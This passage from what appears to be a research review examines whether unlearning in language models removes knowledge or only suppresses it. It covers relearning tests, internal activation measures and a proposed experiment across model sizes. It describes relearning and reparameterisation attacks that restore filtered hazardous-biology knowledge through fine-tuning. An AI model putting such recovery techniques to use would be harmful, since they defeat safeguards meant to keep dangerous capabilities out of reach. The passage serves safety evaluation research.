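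The study did not systematically vary model size. Its main models had 12.6 million parameters for the grammar and 34 million for natural language. An appendix describes a similar gap, in limited cases, when Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters learned to avoid certain formatting styles. The study did not measure how the gap changed between the two sizes.

Even so, the result suggests how a fixed number of steps could create a false effect of size. The example below uses Krishnan and colleagues' learning rates for their smallest and largest GPT-2 models, but the step counts are invented. It assumes the models differ only in learning rate.

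| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00008 |
| Steps until the answers disappear | 100 | 250 |
| Steps until the representations change | 2,000 | 12,500 |
| Result after 3,000 steps | Answers gone, representations changed | Answers gone, representations intact |

The larger model appears more prone to suppression only because its learning rate is lower. Training it for 2.5 times as long would not make up for this, since 7,500 steps is still well short of 12,500. No single number of steps equalises both the drift and the consistent pressure against the answers, because matching the drift would take 18,750 steps, which would give the larger model 2.5 times as much of that pressure as the small one.

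Excess unlearning pressure can slow relearning without removing knowledge. In the grammar experiment, longer fine-tuning began to slow relearning while a linear probe could still read the relevant symbols from the network almost perfectly. Part of the delay must therefore have come from undoing deeper suppression.

The language experiment fits the same account. The researchers pretrained a model on mixed English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but at that stage it could relearn French almost immediately. After about 1,000 steps, relearning French took almost as long as learning it did for a model pretrained only on English. By the definition used here, its French had gone from suppressed to nearly removed. But this was ordinary fine-tuning on English text, and unlearning with NPO or gradient ascent may progress differently.

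Di Gennaro and colleagues criticise fixed training budgets for ignoring how far unlearning has progressed. However, an output-based stopping rule like theirs will probably end training soon after suppression, before much drift. A comparison across model sizes should therefore also test each model after training it for several times as long as the rule requires.

### What relearning speed measures

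A more basic objection to relearning tests is that two models can contain the same information but learn at different speeds. Many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs for every input, and fine-tuning acts on the weights, so its speed can depend on which set a model has. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues used this to prove that the amount of information in a model cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. They also constructed a very simple model that contains no information about its target but learns it in one step.

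They tested the idea on the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered pretraining had made hazardous biology much harder to teach. Before fine-tuning, they changed the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs. After 293 updates, this raised its accuracy on the training questions from 58.5% to 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On held-out questions, its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. This was a short attack with three runs per model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs for up to 10,000 steps. But it shows that how fast a model relearns in a single experiment can depend on more than what it knows.

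Unlearning might change the weights so that later training is faster in large models and slower in small ones. The ratio $R$, which compares relearning in unlearned and filtered models, would then fall with size even if the same amount of knowledge remained.

Rosati and colleagues argue only that a guarantee needs assumptions about how an attack will proceed, not that unlearning or filtering is useless. Researchers who use relearning tests can reasonably respond by reporting the optimiser, the trainable weights and the amount of tuning, and by using the fastest of several attacks for each model. They could also compare how quickly a model relearns forgotten facts with how quickly it learns facts it never saw. Both measurements would start from the same weights, so a general change in learning speed would affect both.

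Testing which facts return after relearning is more convincing than testing how quickly they return. If a model recovers invented facts that were not in the relearning data, such as the book title in the TOFU experiment, those facts almost certainly came from the original weights. Changing the parameterisation could make them easier to recover, but it couldn't supply facts the model had never seen. Failure to recover them is weaker evidence of removal, because the model may still contain them in a form that is slow to retrain.

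### Changes inside the network

Measurements of internal activations could help where relearning speed is ambiguous. Xu and colleagues use several. Their mean PCA distance finds the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most at each layer, measures how far the average activation has moved in that plane, and averages over the layers. They also use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between prompts before and after unlearning:

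$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

Here $K_X$ and $K_Y$ contain the centred similarities between every pair of prompts in the original and unlearned models. A value of 1 means the pattern of similarities is unchanged. Another measure, based on Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

Researchers used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 requests, then fine-tuned it on the forget set. The model started with 78.9% accuracy on that data.

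| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

Accuracy after unlearning was very low at the two higher rates, but the internal distance correctly indicated which model would recover. The distance didn't indicate clean removal, because at the highest rate accuracy on retained data also fell to zero and stayed below 2% after relearning, so the model was broken. A useful internal measurement has to show a large change on forget text and a small change on retained text.

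Xu and colleagues came closest to this with a method that updates only the most influential weights. After unlearning and then fine-tuning on unrelated data, accuracy was 31.5% on the forget set and 53.5% on the retain set, down from an initial 65.5% on the retain set. But they describe the forgetting as only "seemingly irreversible", and the fine-tuning in this test included no forget data. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore most of the lost performance.

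The raw distances are not comparable between models. At the lowest learning rate, Qwen3-14B had a distance of 25.9 and scored 75.2% on the forget data, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a distance of 1.8 and scored 0.1%. Doubling all the activations would double the distance but leave CKA unchanged, so CKA is safer for comparing models of different sizes. Averaging over layers can also hide a change that occurs in only some of them. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that representations barely changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged mostly near the output. Researchers should therefore report results by relative depth and compare them with those of a filtered model of the same size.

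### An experiment that could decide

A good test needs one model family covering at least a hundredfold range, for instance 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters, with the same training text at every size. A second series could increase the text along with the parameters, as developers usually do. The rest of the design would deal with the problems above:

- **Planted facts:** Random facts about invented people appear at known frequencies, in the same varied wording at every size. The main comparison uses facts that all the models learned well.
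- **Filtered references:** At each size, a twin model trains on the same text without the planted facts.
- **Equal forgetting:** Researchers tune each method separately at each size, with the same number of trials, and stop when loss on the target questions matches that of the filtered model. They also save versions trained for two, four and eight times as long.
- **Unseen formats:** The models complete biographies and judge true and false statements. Researchers run the same tests before unlearning, because a model may fail in a new format even when nobody has tried to make it forget. In one test by Wei and colleagues, planting multiple-choice questions more often lowered accuracy on the same questions in fill-in-the-blank form.
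- **Relearning on related facts:** Researchers fine-tune each model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and test it on the rest.
- **Several seeds:** Each size has at least three separate pretraining runs, since one unusual run could look like a trend.

The main result would be the share of knowledge that returns without appearing in the relearning data:

$$S(N) = \frac{A_u(N) - A_f(N)}{A_o(N) - A_f(N)}$$

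$A_u$, $A_f$ and $A_o$ are the accuracies that the unlearned, filtered and original models, each with $N$ parameters, reach on the held-out facts after the same fine-tuning. If they are 50%, 10% and 90%, $S$ is 0.5. A value near 0 is consistent with removal, and a value near 1 indicates almost complete suppression. Researchers should repeat the calculation with the average log-probability of the correct answers, in case accuracy has reached its limit. They should also measure the ratio $R$, since the other ways of expressing a relearning budget can change with model size for unrelated reasons.

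The three views make different predictions about what should happen as models grow.

| Measurement at equal forgetting | Larger models suppress more | Larger models allow cleaner removal | Size mainly protects retained abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge found in unseen formats | Rises | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Share of held-out facts that return, $S$ | Rises | Falls | Stays about the same |
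| Relearning ratio, $R$ | Falls | Rises towards 1 | Stays about the same |
| Internal difference from the filtered model on forget text | Rises | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Retain cost | No clear prediction | Falls | Falls |

Retain cost alone can't distinguish the second view from the third. Retain cost could also fall under the first view, so the experiment could find that larger models keep more of both the knowledge they should retain and the knowledge they should lose. The result might differ between gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, and then no general statement about size would be correct.

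Most of the compute would go to pretraining. If every model were trained on the same text, the largest of the five would use about 70% of it, so adding seeds at the other four sizes would take fairly little. The *Hubble* models could support a pilot, since some were trained with planted facts and have twins trained without them. But their sizes, 1 and 8 billion parameters, are only eightfold apart, and two sizes can't show whether a difference is part of a steady trend.
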